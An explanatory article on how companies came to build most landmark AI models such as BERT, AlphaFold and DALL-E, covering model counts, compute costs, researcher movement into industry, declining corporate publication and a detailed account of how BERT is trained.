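# Company-built landmark AI models such as BERT, AlphaFold and DALL-E, and the shift of basic AI research into industry

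## Which landmark AI models came from companies, and how they are counted

Since the late 2010s, companies have built most of the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that set the direction of AI research, a role universities led in the early 2010s. Google, OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind (a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014) made many of the models that university researchers now adapt, analyze and compare their own work with. The Chinese firms Alibaba and DeepSeek have since joined them. A model's builder decides who may inspect it, so the change also affects which questions researchers outside companies ask, which methods they use and what they study.

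A landmark model is an AI system that many later researchers build on, compare against or react to. No official list exists, so anyone counting them has to make difficult choices about which systems qualify and who gets the credit.

### What a model is and how its makers release it

A model is a program whose behaviour comes more from data than from hand-written rules. Nearly all recent landmark models are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic in which millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, determine the output for a given input. To train one, developers feed it examples, measure how far its output is from the output they wanted, and adjust every parameter slightly to shrink the error, repeating this many times. Training produces a file of numbers. Anyone with the file and a large enough computer can run the model, but understanding the design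 is not enough without the file.

Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Most of it goes into pre-training, the first stage, in which a general model learns from a large body of data. A language model, for instance, learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a vast amount of text, and picks up grammar and factual knowledge in the process. Fine-tuning is further, cheaper training that adapts the pre-trained model to a task. A hospital research group might fine-tune a general English model on a few thousand labelled medical notes. Many groups can afford fine-tuning but not pre-training, so they depend on access to the weights of a model someone else has pre-trained.

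Outsiders can download and run an open-weight model's parameters, though its maker may keep back the training data and code. Some licences allow any use, some rule out certain uses, and some permit only non-commercial work. A fully open model comes with its training data and training code as well as its parameters. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, releases its OLMo language models this way. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its owner's service, if at all. Often that service is an API (application programming interface), which lets a researcher's program send requests to a model on the owner's computers and receive answers. The researcher never sees the parameters, and the owner can alter or withdraw the model. Other closed models are available only through a website or app.

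Researchers depend on a company when they cannot do, repeat or extend their work without something the company controls. A closed model creates this dependence almost by definition. An open-weight model creates less of it, because the company cannot take back the copies that thousands of people already have, but outsiders still cannot repeat the training. They can only attempt independent reproduction, building an equivalent model from published descriptions and whatever data they can find.

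Basic research aims to understand or extend what is possible, without a specific product in mind. Applied research starts from a product or a practical problem. Companies do both. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is an example of basic research, since DeepMind had no product planned for it. The Transformer, a network design from Google, is harder to classify. Google tested it on machine translation, a service it offers, but almost every large language model now uses the design.

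### Fifteen systems and where their ideas came from

The table lists fifteen landmark systems from 2012 on. Its last column is a judgement, because most of these systems combine several ideas and most of those ideas have precedents.

| Year | System and what it does | Maker | Type of maker | Release | Where the main idea came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet: recognises objects in photographs | University of Toronto | University | Paper and code | Convolutional networks: the Japanese broadcaster NHK (1980), AT&T Bell Labs (1989) |
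| 2013 | word2vec: turns words into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning | Google | Company | Code and word vectors | Neural language models: Université de Montréal (2003) |
| 2014 | GANs: generate images by training two networks against each other | Université de Montréal | University | Paper and code | The same group |
| 2015 | ResNet: recognises images with very deep networks | Microsoft | Company | Paper and weights | Microsoft, months after related "highway networks" from the Swiss institute IDSIA |
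| 2016 | AlphaGo: plays Go | DeepMind (Google) | Company | Paper only | Tree search by random play: French academic researchers (2006) |
| 2017 | Transformer: a network design, first for translation | Google | Company | Paper and code | The attention mechanism: Université de Montréal (2014) |
| 2018 | ELMo: represents words according to their context | Allen Institute for AI, University of Washington | Non-profit with university | Code and weights | The same group, alongside Salesforce (2017) |
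| 2018 | BERT: a pre-trained model for analysing text | Google | Company | Code and weights | Fine-tuning a pre-trained language model: Google (2015), then fast.ai with an Irish research centre, and OpenAI (both 2018) |
| 2020 | GPT-3: generates text | OpenAI | Company | API | The Transformer: Google (2017); next-word pre-training at scale: OpenAI (2018–19) |
| 2020 | AlphaFold 2: predicts the shapes of proteins | DeepMind (Google) | Company | Code and weights (2021) | Reading structure from related protein sequences: university groups (around 2010) |
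| 2021 | DALL-E: makes images from text | OpenAI | Company | Unreleased; successor as a web service (2022) | Neural text-to-image generation: Toronto (2015), Michigan (2016) |
| 2021 | Latent diffusion: makes images at lower computing cost | LMU Munich and Heidelberg, with the start-up Runway | University with company | Code and weights | Diffusion models: Stanford (2015), Berkeley (2020) |
| 2023 | Llama: generates text | Meta | Company | Weights, to approved researchers | The Transformer: Google (2017); training smaller models for longer: DeepMind (2022) |
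| 2023 | GraphCast: forecasts weather | Google DeepMind | Company | Code and weights | Neural weather forecasting: a European public forecasting centre and university groups (2018–20) |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-R1: reasons step by step before it answers | DeepSeek | Company | Open weights | Reasoning models trained by trial and error: OpenAI (2024) |

Companies made eleven of the fifteen landmark models. (OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and added a profit-making arm in 2019, before GPT-3.) For six of those eleven (word2vec, AlphaGo, the Transformer, AlphaFold 2, DALL-E and GraphCast), the main idea came from universities or public bodies. Conversely, AlexNet, usually the first example given of what a university group could do, used a type of network that laboratories at a broadcaster and a telephone company had developed decades earlier.

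The last column differs for the recent language models, since GPT-3, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 each build mainly on work done a few years earlier by the same company or another one. But fifteen hand-picked rows are weak evidence for a trend, and the classification depends on how far back one looks. Trial-and-error learning, the technique behind DeepSeek-R1, goes back to university work of the 1980s, so a stricter historian could classify that row as academic.

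### The counts

Counts too large for a hand-made table usually come from a database that the research organisation Epoch AI maintains. It lists 3,731 models, 1,128 of them labelled "notable". Each year Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) charts the notable models, and most of the figures people quote about industry and academia come from these charts.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counted 95 notable models for 2025, using a copy of the database dated 12 February 2026. Industry produced 87 (91.6%), industry and academia together produced five, academia produced one, and other kinds of organisation produced two. OpenAI led with 19, followed by Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11, which together made up over two-fifths of the year's total.

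Companies lead by a similarly wide margin in the totals for 2014 to 2025. Google has 191 notable models (including DeepMind's), Meta has 86 and OpenAI has 59. The leading universities, Stanford and Beijing's Tsinghua, have 26 each. The totals for the nine universities among the twenty most productive organisations add up to 169, fewer than Google's.

According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), academia produced more notable models than industry until 2014, and industry has led since. The figures below for recent years are those first published in each annual edition. The 2023 figures come from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), and the 2022 figures come from Silicon Republic's *Industry has overtaken academia in AI dominance, report claims*, a news article about the preceding edition.

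| Year of release | Industry | Industry with academia | Academia | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 32 | – | 3 | Silicon Republic |
| 2023 | 51 | 21 | 15 | Stanford HAI, 2024 edition |
| 2024 | 55 | 5 | 0 | Stanford HAI, 2025 edition |
| 2025 | 87 | 5 | 1 | Stanford HAI, 2026 edition |

Epoch AI's staff keep adding models to past years, and the revisions are large, so these counts don't form a consistent time series. The 2025 edition had 61 notable models for 2024. A year later, the 2024 total in the chart of release types was 98. Going by first counts, output rose by more than half in 2025, from 61 to 95, but compared with the revised 2024 total, it fell slightly.

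Models also drop out of the count, and the total for 2018 fell from 51 to 37 between the two editions. Google's running total rose by only four, from 187 to 191, although the newer edition credits Google with 12 models in 2025 alone, so some older Google models must have lost the label. A stricter citation rule may be the reason. Epoch AI now requires more than 5,000 citations for a model to qualify by citations, though its short description of the dataset still gives the figure as 1,000.

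In the same data, 45 of the 95 models from 2025 were released through an API, the most common route, and unrestricted open weights came second. Training code has become much scarcer. Stanford HAI found that makers withheld it for 80 of the 95 models and released it as open source for four. In 2020, about as many models had open-source training code as had unreleased code. Outsiders can run and adapt a model with its weights alone, but the weights give them little help in checking how its maker produced it.

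### What the counts can and cannot show

Epoch AI counts a model as notable if it has more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, the best performance of its time on a task of real interest, or comparable historical significance. A model also qualifies if its training cost more than $1 million or at least 1% of the most expensive training run so far, whichever is greater. Epoch's staff can add models that seem just as important on other grounds.

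Two of these criteria strongly favor companies over universities. Hardly any university runs a service with a million users. Stanford HAI estimated that Google spent about $191 million training Gemini Ultra in 2023, which would put the cost threshold at about $1.9 million, and the threshold rises whenever a model sets a new cost record. An expensive company model therefore qualifies on release, whereas a cheap university model has to beat all others at some task or wait years to collect enough citations. Some of industry's 91.6% share follows from this definition.

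The search process biases the newest figures in the same direction. Epoch AI's staff follow the news, the main laboratories' announcements and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). They typically add the most prominent releases within days, while less prominent ones can take months. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018 and weaker in fields such as audio. Stanford HAI cautioned that the zero for academia in 2024 meant that Epoch AI had identified no notable academic models, and that papers from universities often take longer to win recognition.

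Epoch AI's list for 2024 grew by 37 models after the first count, to 98. Even if all 37 came from universities, which is hardly plausible, industry would still have 55 of the 98, provided its original 55 models all stayed on the list. Late additions therefore make the exact share for a recent year unreliable, but they seem unlikely to overturn industry's majority.

Models built jointly by companies and universities raise a different counting problem. Epoch AI classes a model as a collaboration only when at least 30% of the authors come from each side. Only one of the Transformer paper's eight authors gave a university affiliation, so the model counts as industry. Latent diffusion had five authors, one of them at the company Runway, so it counts as academic. The effect shows in Stanford HAI's 2025 figures, where the tally by organisation lists four notable models for Tsinghua and three for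 the University of Illinois, but the tally by sector lists only one from academia. Universities contributed to more of that year's models than the sector tally shows, mostly as partners.

Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* reprocesses the same Epoch AI records as Stanford's charts, so its agreement with them is not independent confirmation. A better check is Ecosystem Graphs, a separate Stanford database of foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many uses. Of the 149 it lists for 2023, Stanford HAI attributed 108 (72.5%) to industry and 28 (18.8%) to academia, a smaller lead for industry than in the latest notable-model counts. A larger share of models was also open, with 98 of the 149 having downloadable weights. The two databases cover different sets of models and the years differ, so the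 comparison is loose, but the difference in openness is what one would expect if closed release is most common among the most prominent systems.

The shift to industry is clearest among the largest AI models. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) found in *Science* that industry's share of these models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. The share of papers presented at leading AI conferences with at least one industry co-author rose much more slowly, from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020, and universities still wrote most of the papers.

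The counts are least useful as a guide to ideas. Epoch AI's database includes only systems that somebody trained. Its criteria page gives the example of an early theoretical study of learning machines, which the staff call historically significant but exclude because it describes no trained model. Another excluded paper, *Scaling scaling laws with board games*, studied how performance grows with compute, using small models that set no records. Both papers are basic research. Each system that qualifies adds one to the total, so AlphaFold 2 counts the same as a chatbot upgrade that its maker replaces six months later.

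Publication data give nearly the opposite picture of who does AI research. Stanford HAI found that academia produced 68.1% of 2024 AI publications with a known affiliation, and industry 11.5%. Industry's count among each year's 100 most-cited AI publications fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024, while its share of notable models rose. The drop seems more likely to mean that companies publish less of what they know than that their ideas matter less to other researchers. Lynch (2026) reports in *Inside the AI Index* that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much major AI companies disclose about their models, fell from 58 points to 40 in a year, and that companies often disclose the least about the most capable models.

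## Why companies took the lead in basic AI research

Economists had good reasons to expect companies to leave basic research to universities. Richard Nelson (1959), in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*, argued that nobody can foresee where a basic finding will prove useful. The company that pays for it may have no business in that area, and competitors can use a published result for free. Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that selling the finding doesn't solve the problem, because buyers cannot judge its value until they have seen it, and by then they already have it for free. Both concluded that private firms would do less basic research than society needs, which is still a standard argument for funding universities with public money.

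Some large firms paid for basic research all the same. AT&T's Bell Labs, the best-known case, produced the transistor and information theory. Nathan Rosenberg (1990), in *Why Do Firms Do Basic Research (With Their Own Money)?*, offered several reasons. A company that discovers something can sometimes earn enough from its head start to cover the cost, even if everybody copies the discovery later. It also needs its own scientists to follow what universities discover, and those scientists learn more from outside colleagues if they have results to share. Nelson had already noted that a company with products in many fields is more likely to find a use for an unexpected result.

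From about 1980, large American companies pulled back from science. Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi (2018), in *The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D*, found that company scientists in a range of industries published less and less between 1980 and 2006. Investors also came to value a firm's scientific research less, while they valued its patents about as much as before. The economists linked the change to globalisation and to companies' narrower range of businesses, and did not think science had become less useful for invention.

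In a later paper, *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (2021), Arora, Belenzon and Lia Sheer used the scientific articles that patents cite to trace who built on whose research. Companies did more research when their own inventors used it and less when rivals did.

That result helps explain why basic AI research moved the other way, into industry, in the 2010s. Google was the kind of broad company Nelson had described, with a search engine, an advertising business, a translation service, a video site and a phone system. A better way of processing language or images could improve all of them. Basic findings in AI also became products unusually quickly. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, who tracked industry's share of the largest models, pointed out that Google's researchers developed the Transformer as an advance in basic research and that companies were using it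 in products almost at once.

Drug research is easier to divide between universities and companies than AI research. A university can identify a new drug target at a reasonable cost, and a company can then pay for the clinical trials. With AI, Neil Thompson says in *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, "you can't break it apart in an easy way". To improve ChatGPT, for example, a researcher has to build on the whole existing model, which OpenAI owns and which few universities could afford to run or retrain.

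Rivals seemed to have limited use for what the companies gave away. Anyone could read the Transformer paper, but few readers had Google's data centres or users. This protected Google less than it seemed to, since OpenAI, a small laboratory in 2017, built its GPT models on Google's design. The AI boom still doesn't refute Nelson and Arrow, because it rests on a handful of very large companies with many products, and most firms still do no basic AI research.

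### The cost of computing

In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) measured how far universities had fallen behind in compute. They studied about 650 notable models from an early version of Epoch AI's database and classed a model as large-scale if its training compute was in the top quarter of models from the same period. Academic laboratories made about 65% of the large-scale models in the early 2010s, but only about 10% in the early 2020s. Teams entirely from industry made around 81% in 2022.

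Besiroglu and his co-authors left out models that qualified only through wide use or prominent deployment, so their sample avoids one of the biases in the newer counts.

Because the definition is relative, a university could use more compute every year and still drop out of the top quarter, as many probably did. The compute used to train models had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, whereas Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for progress in computer chips, implies a doubling every two years. Over a decade, the first rate multiplies compute by about a million (2²⁰) and the second by 32 (2⁵). Better chips would have covered only a small part of that growth, so keeping up required much larger budgets.

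According to Ahmed and his co-authors, US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, the same amount that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had spent on DeepMind alone in 2019. They also put industry's worldwide spending on AI in 2021 at more than $340 billion, but that total covers much more than research, so the DeepMind figure is the fairer comparison. OpenAI said it added a profit-making arm because it needed more money for compute and talent.

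Besides money, companies have the engineering staff that large models require. Besiroglu and colleagues noted that training a very large model means splitting the work across many machines, often with custom software, and repairing the run when hardware fails. Companies employ engineers for this, while a PhD student usually works alone or in a small team. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also rent out computing power, so they can provide machines to their own researchers at cost, while a university would have to pay the market price.

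In papers at the 2021 NeurIPS conference, one of the field's main meetings, teams with industry authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as other teams did. Yet only about 30% of the industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academics. The gap was widest at the top, where a few company groups trained the models that other researchers then studied. Of 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, industry laboratories made 16 on their own and academic institutions made one.

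Some academics also had little interest in competing at that scale. A small improvement on a well-studied task teaches a scientist little, even if it is worth a great deal to a company that sells the service. Part of the fall from 65% to 10% may therefore reflect academics' choice of topics, though the data are not enough to separate that choice from a lack of money. China is a partial exception, because government-sponsored laboratories there, such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, received enough money and compute to train large models. Chinese research organisations built a notable fraction of the large models from outside industry.

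### The movement of researchers

Companies also hired AI researchers who could have worked in universities. Ahmed and his co-authors found that 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry in 2004, and almost 70% in 2020. Companies' hiring of AI faculty rose eightfold from 2006, while the number of computer science faculty grew far more slowly.

The PhD figures come from the Taulbee Survey, an annual survey of North American computing departments. Stanford HAI charts more recent results from the same survey, and its counts are more informative than the percentages.

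| Year | To industry | To academia | All three sectors, with government | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 154 | 49% |
| 2016 | 134 | 63 | 201 | 67% |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 219 | 70% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 362 | 77% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 388 | 72% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 442 | 65% |

Between 2010 and 2020, the number of new AI PhDs taking academic jobs fell only slightly, from 72 to 61, while the number going to industry doubled. Academic hiring did not grow even though the field and its student numbers were expanding quickly.

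The pattern changed after 2022. The total number of graduates rose by 80 in two years, with 66 more going to academia, eight more to industry and six more to government. The share going to industry fell by twelve percentage points in the chapter's chart, but Stanford HAI, in its summary of the chapter, describes that share as flat and all of the growth as going to academia. Stanford HAI sees the change as a challenge to the idea of a "brain drain" from universities.

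It may be premature to conclude that academia is regaining new AI PhDs. The Computing Research Association, which runs the survey, has since published 2025 results covering computing PhDs in all specialties. Among 63 departments that reported every year, industry's share of PhDs awarded in the United States fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025. Academia's share fell from 40.1% to 33.1% between 2024 and 2025. If AI specialists followed the same pattern, academia's earlier gain reflected a temporary dip in company hiring, perhaps connected with the technology layoffs of 2022 and 2023. Some of the yearly changes may also come from which departments replied, since the survey's response rate has ranged from 61% to 83% since 2004, according to Our World in Data's *Employer of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada*.

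A first job is also a poor guide to where somebody will be working ten years later. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) followed the careers of 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021 by matching their academic papers to US Census Bureau payroll records. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. "Industry" here means any employer other than a university or similar college, so it includes hospitals as well as Google.

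The median age of industry researchers fell from 39 to 37 over the period, while in academia it stayed at about 42. The share of academic AI researchers leaving academia each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% through the 2010s and into the early 2020s. Among those under 40, it rose from 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. After 2017, the additional young researchers leaving academia went to large, long-established firms, while moves to other employers held steady. Akcigit and his co-authors connect this with the Transformer, which favored companies that already had data and computers. The timing fits, but much else changed at the big technology firms in those years, so the timing alone can't show which change was responsible.

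Pay in industry and academia diverged most at the top. The threshold for the best-paid 1% of researchers in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. In academia it rose from $301,000 to $392,000, so the gap grew fivefold, to about $1.5 million a year. Average pay differed much less. Between 2011 and 2021, men working on AI averaged $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in academia, and women averaged $113,000 and $77,000. Average academic pay in AI fell by 22% after inflation between 2001 and 2021, partly because the later sample contains more PhD students and part-time teachers.

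About 70% of the AI researchers who moved from universities to industry were still there five years later. At most roughly 30% returned to universities, and the share may be lower because some may have moved abroad or become self-employed and so dropped out of the payroll records. Others never leave academia completely. The share of academic AI researchers with more than one job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021, and the true figure is probably higher because the records don't include consultancy fees.

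Companies identify many of these recruits through academic publishing. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) tested this in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, using submissions to ICLR, a leading AI conference that publishes both accepted and rejected papers along with the referees' scores. Among about 18,000 people who first submitted between 2017 and 2020, they compared accepted authors with rejected authors who had similar scores and backgrounds. They estimated the effect of acceptance on job moves using difference-in-differences, which here means comparing how much the rate of changing employer shifted in each group after the decision.

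Having a paper accepted raised a researcher's chance of moving to one of six big firms (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM) by about 3 percentage points after a year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. Students and postdoctoral researchers moved most. Acceptance made male students more likely to join the big firms and female students more likely to take permanent-track university posts. Referees' decisions on borderline papers involve a good deal of luck, so the comparison between accepted and rejected papers is fairly close to an experiment. However, the list of firms leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, and the sample ends before those two became major employers.

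Researchers who move to industry tend to publish less and patent more. Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who went to industry with academics who moved to another university, so that both groups had changed jobs. Three years later, the group in industry wrote about 65% fewer papers a year relative to the other group, and their patents had risen more than sixfold. Miserocchi and colleagues found a similar drop in publishing using different records. Five years after moving to a big firm, researchers published 57% fewer papers overall, and 46% fewer on AI, than those who had taken permanent-track university posts.

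They estimate from this that about 1,050 AI papers a year, and almost 2,000 in the rest of computer science, never appear because researchers chose big firms over universities. They treat the figure with caution. Some researchers may have published unusually fast to get hired, in which case their output would have fallen anyway. The comparison group, new university lecturers, must also publish to keep their jobs. Counting papers also leaves out software such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, which Meta and Google developed and universities now use everywhere. The loss is clearer for computer science as a whole than for the most influential AI research, since people who moved to the big firms produced more high-impact AI papers but less high-impact work in other areas of computer science.

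### Why companies published, and why they publish less

For most of the 2010s, AI companies published their research even though rivals could use it, in large part because publishing helped them recruit. Researchers who had built their careers on publications wanted to continue publishing, and students could see from a company's papers which laboratory was doing the interesting work. DeepMind went furthest, and a source told Sifted, a news site that covers European start-ups, that "the early premise was that you'd only be researching". According to the search company Zeta Alpha, DeepMind wrote 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022, more than Microsoft, Stanford or Berkeley.

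Besiroglu and colleagues collect further motives from research on corporate science. Papers advertise technical skill to investors and customers, and publishing an idea prevents competitors from patenting it. Releasing code or model weights lets outsiders find faults, test the model and suggest improvements. It also trains future employees on the company's tools and can increase sales of other products, such as cloud computing. These motives fit Rosenberg's account of why firms pay for basic research, with the outsiders' unpaid work as an added benefit.

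Even in the years when companies published openly, they shared less than universities. Besiroglu and his co-authors checked 94 NeurIPS papers from 2018 to 2021 that presented new models, and found that 73% came with code. They estimated that a paper written entirely by industry authors was about 32 percentage points less likely to include code than one written entirely by academics. The sample is small, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction is what one would expect from the incentives.

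ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, gave companies a reason to publish less of their research. It was hugely popular and built on a design that Google had published, making it the clearest example yet of a rival profiting from a company's basic research. In March 2023 OpenAI described GPT-4 without disclosing its size, hardware or training method, citing competition and safety. The United Nations University noted that by 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had stopped disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of their most resource-intensive systems.

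Google DeepMind also tightened its rules on papers. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) cites an April 2025 *Financial Times* report, based on interviews with seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that the laboratory had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. "Strategic" papers on generative AI, which produces text or images, had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one of the scientists: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now".

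A six-month delay is a nuisance in such a fast-moving field, but outsiders eventually get the result. Selective publication would do more damage. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports former researchers' claims that DeepMind held back work showing Google's own models performing poorly and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. If so, the published papers give too favourable a picture, and readers can't correct for it. However, these articles all rely on the same *Financial Times* report, so they don't confirm one another.

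The change only partly fits what Arora, Belenzon and Sheer's work would lead one to expect. Companies did publish less of their AI research as rivals made more use of it. But unlike American industry after 1980, they did not cut the research itself, because they could now earn far more from using it themselves. For universities, secret research at a company may be worse than none, because the company still hires researchers but outsiders can't read their papers.

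### Public computing for researchers

Governments have tried to give academics some of the resources they lack, mostly by paying for compute. The largest American attempt is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computers, data and models for researchers. In January 2023, its planning group asked for $2.6 billion over six years. A year later, the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of academic computer science, opened a much smaller pilot. It uses existing public supercomputers and donations from companies, so academics still rely partly on the technology companies from which they want independence. Nvidia promised $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft promised $20 million in cloud credits.

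The pilot's successor depends on a permanent operations centre established in 2026. When the foundation invited bids for the centre in 2025, it offered up to $35 million over five years. That money is for coordinating the machines and helping researchers get access to them, not for a new supercomputer. Even the $2.6 billion in the original plan came to about $430 million a year, less than a third of what Alphabet spent on DeepMind in 2019.

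Vista, a supercomputer at the University of Texas that serves the pilot, has 600 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips. Meta used up to 16,000 Nvidia H100s, which are roughly comparable, to train the largest version of Llama 3.1 in 2024. A project that took over the whole of Vista would have about 4% as many chips. Britain has gone further with Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, which opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 Grace Hopper chips, about a third of Meta's number. That is enough to train a substantial model, but only if other scientists stop using the machine during the training.

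The largest self-supervised model (one that learns from unlabelled data) that Besiroglu and colleagues found from an academic-led team was ProtT5-XXL, a model of protein sequences. Its developers had access to supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, among the most powerful public machines in the world, but still used less than 1% of the compute used for the largest industry model. Ahmed and his co-authors found that Canadian academics' demand for AI chips on the national computing platform had grown 25-fold since 2013, and that the platform could meet only about 20% of it in recent years.

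Matching a company's compute is therefore a poor target for these programmes, and few of their advocates propose it. Besiroglu and his co-authors would reserve public compute for work that companies have little reason to do, such as examining how large models fail or building models for neglected diseases and less widely spoken languages. Ahmed and his co-authors want universities to have enough capacity to audit companies' models and build alternatives, regardless of how much of the field's research they do. Eastwood reports that Nur Ahmed has suggested an international laboratory like CERN, the European physics centre, where countries would pool their money. Ahmed and his co-authors also point to the Canada Research Chairs, which provide salaries and research funds, as a way to keep good people in universities. Keeping them seems at least as important as buying chips, since computing clusters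 need engineers to run them.

Some researchers have turned the companies down. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), Bharat Chandar, an economist at Stanford, and Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, explain why they stayed in academia while friends and colleagues left. They worry that if the experts on AI all work for its makers, society will lose the expertise it needs to govern what those companies build. Neither of them trains large models, so they gave up less research equipment by staying than someone who does would have.

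They also describe an advantage that public supercomputers can't supply, which is that company researchers use models months ahead of anything the public can see. By OpenAI's own figures, AI agents there do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day the median researcher works.

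## BERT and how it reorganised language research

Google released BERT in October 2018, and within little more than a year it was the usual starting point for research in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds programs to work with human language. Google published the method and gave away the trained model, so university researchers could study how BERT worked as well as use it.

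### How BERT learns

BERT stands for Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers. An encoder is the part of Google's Transformer design that turns a text into lists of numbers, one list per word. Each list depends on the surrounding words, so "bank" gets one list in a sentence about a river and another in a sentence about a loan. Researchers use BERT to sort texts into categories, pick out names or find the passage that answers a question. It can't hold a conversation because it has no decoder, the part that writes text.

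Most earlier language models learned by predicting each word from the words to its left. If a network with many layers also sees the words to the right, information about each word leaks back to its own position through its neighbours, and the model can copy the answer. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, avoided this by hiding the words that the model has to predict, as in a fill-in-the-blank test. Their training program randomly picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each stretch of text.

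In the BERT paper's example, the sentence is "my dog is hairy" and the program has picked the fourth word. Eight times out of ten it replaces "hairy" with a blank symbol, so the model receives "my dog is ___". One time in ten it puts in a random word, such as "apple", and one time in ten it leaves the sentence unchanged. The model has to predict "hairy" in every case.

To fill in the blank, the smaller version of BERT first turns each token into a list of 768 numbers, which also reflects the token's position. In each of its 12 layers, every position then takes in information from all the others, so the list at the blank comes to reflect "dog" as well as "is". The last step scores all 30,000 tokens in the vocabulary as candidates for the blank and converts the scores into probabilities. If "hairy" gets probability p, the error is −ln p. A probability of 2% gives an error of 3.9, and a probability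 of 50% gives 0.7. Training gradually reduces these errors, but the model can't always be right, because "brown" or "hungry" would fit the blank equally well. It learns which words are likely in which surroundings, which requires a good deal of grammar and some knowledge of the subject, in this case dogs.

The 80/10/10 rule exists because the blank symbol never occurs in real text, and a model that only had to make predictions at blanks could neglect the visible words. Since any visible word might be wrong, BERT has to compute a useful description for every position, and the unchanged cases bias that description towards the actual word. Random words replace only 1.5% of all tokens, too few to do much harm. The exact mix mattered little on a test of logical inference after fine-tuning, where accuracy was 84.3% when Devlin and his co-authors used the blank every time and 84.2% with the mixed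 rule. The mix helped more when they used BERT's lists of numbers without fine-tuning to find names in news stories, where it raised the score from 94.0 to 94.9.

BERT's second training task was to judge whether one passage followed another or came from elsewhere in the collection. Later researchers found they could drop this task with no loss in performance.

The smaller model, BERT-base, has 110 million parameters, and BERT-large has 340 million in 24 layers. Google trained both on 3.3 billion words from English Wikipedia and a collection of books, going through the text about 40 times. Each model took four days to train, BERT-base on 16 of Google's own TPU chips and BERT-large on 64. That was a lot of computing power for a university group in 2018, though tiny by the standards of later models.

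To fine-tune BERT, a researcher adds one output layer and trains the whole model on labelled examples. In BERT-base, the new layer for a task with K labels is a table of K × 768 numbers, so a classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative adds 1,536 numbers to the model's 110 million. A researcher who started from the released model could repeat every result in the paper in at most an hour on one cloud TPU, or in a few hours on an ordinary graphics processor.

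BERT-large scored 80.5 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, where the previous leader, OpenAI's first GPT model, had scored 72.8. Including those in GLUE, BERT set records on eleven tasks. On SQuAD, where a program has to find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage, several BERT models combined scored 93.2, compared with 91.2 for people.

### The models BERT built on

BERT combined ideas that other groups had published within the previous year or so, several of them outside large companies.

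| Model (2018, except GPT's Transformer design) | Makers | Training text | Use of context | Adapting it to a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | Allen Institute for AI, University of Washington | About 30 million sentences | Left and right separately, then joined | Feed its output into a separate network for each task |
| ULMFiT | fast.ai, Insight Centre in Ireland | 103 million words of Wikipedia | One direction per model | Fine-tune the whole model |
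| GPT | OpenAI | 800 million words of books | Left only | Fine-tune the whole model |
| BERT | Google | 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia | Both sides together | Fine-tune the whole model |

In *Deep contextualized word representations*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) showed how much a pre-trained model, ELMo, could add to existing systems. They froze ELMo's parameters and fed its output into systems for six tasks, and each system set a new record. The score on SQuAD rose from 81.1 to 85.8. They released the model and code. One of them, Kenton Lee, is listed under the University of Washington on the ELMo paper and under Google on the BERT paper.

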